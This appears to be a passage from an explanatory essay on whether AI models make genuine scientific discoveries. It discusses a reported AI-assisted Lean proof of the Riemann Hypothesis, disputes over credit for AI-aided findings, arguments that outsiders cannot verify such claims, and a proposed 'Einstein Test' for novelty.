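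Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Dunn, whose own techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". That would make it an impressive middle guess. It is harder to tell how much of the work was the model's, because OpenAI departed from its standard procedure for this problem.

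Quanta Magazine reports another case, in which an AI system found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. This doesn't fit the idea that models can only repeat the most common claims in their training text, since the published record suggested that no such object existed.

### A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that the next day the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers. One team has since compressed the proof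 to about 76,000 lines, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026).

Riemann posed the question and computers checked the proof, so the remaining issue is who had the ideas. In a note published with the proof, Alpöge writes that he chose the direction by taking two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting and finding the right situation in which to combine them again. From there, he writes, Claude far outpaced him.

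He gives one example of what Claude contributed. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument about a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a zero repeats, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √X long for a sum of length X, so a sum of length 1,000,000 would need a chain of 1,000. This looks like a guess by analogy, which the rest of the proof had to justify. The evidence is the recollection of one collaborator, who works for the company that makes Claude.

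Such work can involve many failed attempts. In an earlier case, in August, Anthropic asked Claude to try to settle the hypothesis. Claude did not succeed, but it improved a related result, raising the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis to at least 67.2 per cent. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 copies of itself to vet its approaches. Anthropic describes the improvement as an unintended by-product, which is unusual because people chose the exact question in nearly all the other cases.

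### Discoveries outside mathematics

In most sciences no program can verify a result in a day, and it is harder than in mathematics to separate a model's ideas from those of the people it worked with. On 23 September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

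The dispute is about who came up with the hypothesis, so an experiment on the enzymes wouldn't settle it. Claude made a middle guess if the Copenhagen group gave it observations and it proposed the interpretation, but it was restating the group's idea if their findings already contained that interpretation. A full record of the conversations would show which happened.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) avoided the problem by using research questions from unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents had no papers to copy from. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two projects, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the projects.

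Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them stricter. The projects still illustrate how open-ended research differs from mathematics. An Erdős problem has an exact criterion for success, and Lean can check whether a proof is complete. In open-ended research, the agent must also judge which experiments are worth doing and whether the results support its claim, so the weaknesses that models showed when choosing between explanations would matter more.

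### When outsiders cannot see the training data

Before most of these results, Mossel (January 2026) argued in *The Refutability Gap* that claims about models making discoveries are not scientific, because nobody can refute them. Outsiders can't search the training text, so they can't verify that a finding is new. Companies keep changing their models, so nobody can repeat the work. Companies also omit users' conversations with the models, which may contain the decisive idea, and rarely report failed attempts.

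The episode with GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems supports Mossel, and so does a dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster were working on the problem when OpenAI announced a solution in September. Information Age reports that they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Nobody outside the company can check what data its model had been given.

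FunSearch's collection of 512 cards was probably not copied from the model's training text. Anyone can check that it contains no set, and it beat a record that specialists followed closely, so they would probably have noticed if a larger collection had already been published. The case is stronger for the Riemann Hypothesis, because an earlier published proof would have been noticed. But this only shows that the proof is new. Mossel's complaint about missing conversations still applies to the question of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

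The Erdős set does better, because Adamczewski and Bloom designed it with similar complaints in mind. They fixed the list of problems in advance, reported every failure in the main run and gave the model no human guidance. Outsiders couldn't repeat the runs with the same pre-release model, but Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, so its success on that problem was not a fluke. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts fall in between, because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried but released neither the model nor the prompts.

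None of this rules out that the ingredients of a solution were in the training text. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Even if the ingredients were in the training text, that wouldn't count against a middle guess, so Mossel's objection most weakens claims about strong guesses.

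### Looking for a strong guess

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann Hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A new type of mathematics would be a strong guess, and a new connection could be a middle one. The quasi-Riemann proof seems to have needed only connections. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford thinks it combined things people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put together. His first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis is quite different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Nobody yet understands that proof well enough to say whether it contains a new concept.

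In physics, new concepts have often come before anyone could measure what they described. Derman, in *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature*, objects to the idea that a program could have found Newton's law of gravity,

F = GmM/r²

by fitting a curve to measured forces. Newton had no such measurements, since the pull between two small objects was too weak to detect at the time. He started from Kepler's descriptions of how the planets move. To explain them he needed the force law and also a law of motion, F = ma, which says how a body responds to a force. Neither law predicts an orbit without the other. Newton had to propose both, work out what they implied together and find that Kepler's laws followed.

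Derman is right that curve fitting doesn't do what Newton did. But his argument is about regression, and a model that proposed laws in words and then deduced their consequences would be working much more like Newton. Astra's proof of problem 548 followed that pattern, though in mathematics and with existing concepts. Nobody can test whether a current model could discover Newton's laws, because they appear many times in its training data.

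The Einstein Test is a proposed way around this. Experts would choose a historical breakthrough and assemble what people knew before it. A system would train only on that material. The testers would then describe a problem that troubled scientists at the time, such as the behaviour of light before Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. The system could request the result of any experiment that was possible then. It would pass if it produced a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

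Passing the test would answer Mossel's point about novelty, since the testers would know exactly what the system had read. They would have to word the problem carefully, because telling the system to think about someone falling from a roof would give away the step that Zahavy considers beyond a language model. Later text left in by mistake, such as a modern footnote in an old book, could also reveal the answer.

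A failure would be hard to interpret, because today's models owe much of their ability to the quantity of modern text they are trained on. Ranke-4B, for example, is a family of models for historical research, trained from scratch on old texts that end in 1913 for the earliest version. With 4 billion parameters, that model is tiny by current standards, so it might fail to find general relativity because it reasons poorly about everything. The cutoff is also too late for this test. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so the training text may already contain the idea that the model would be supposed to guess.
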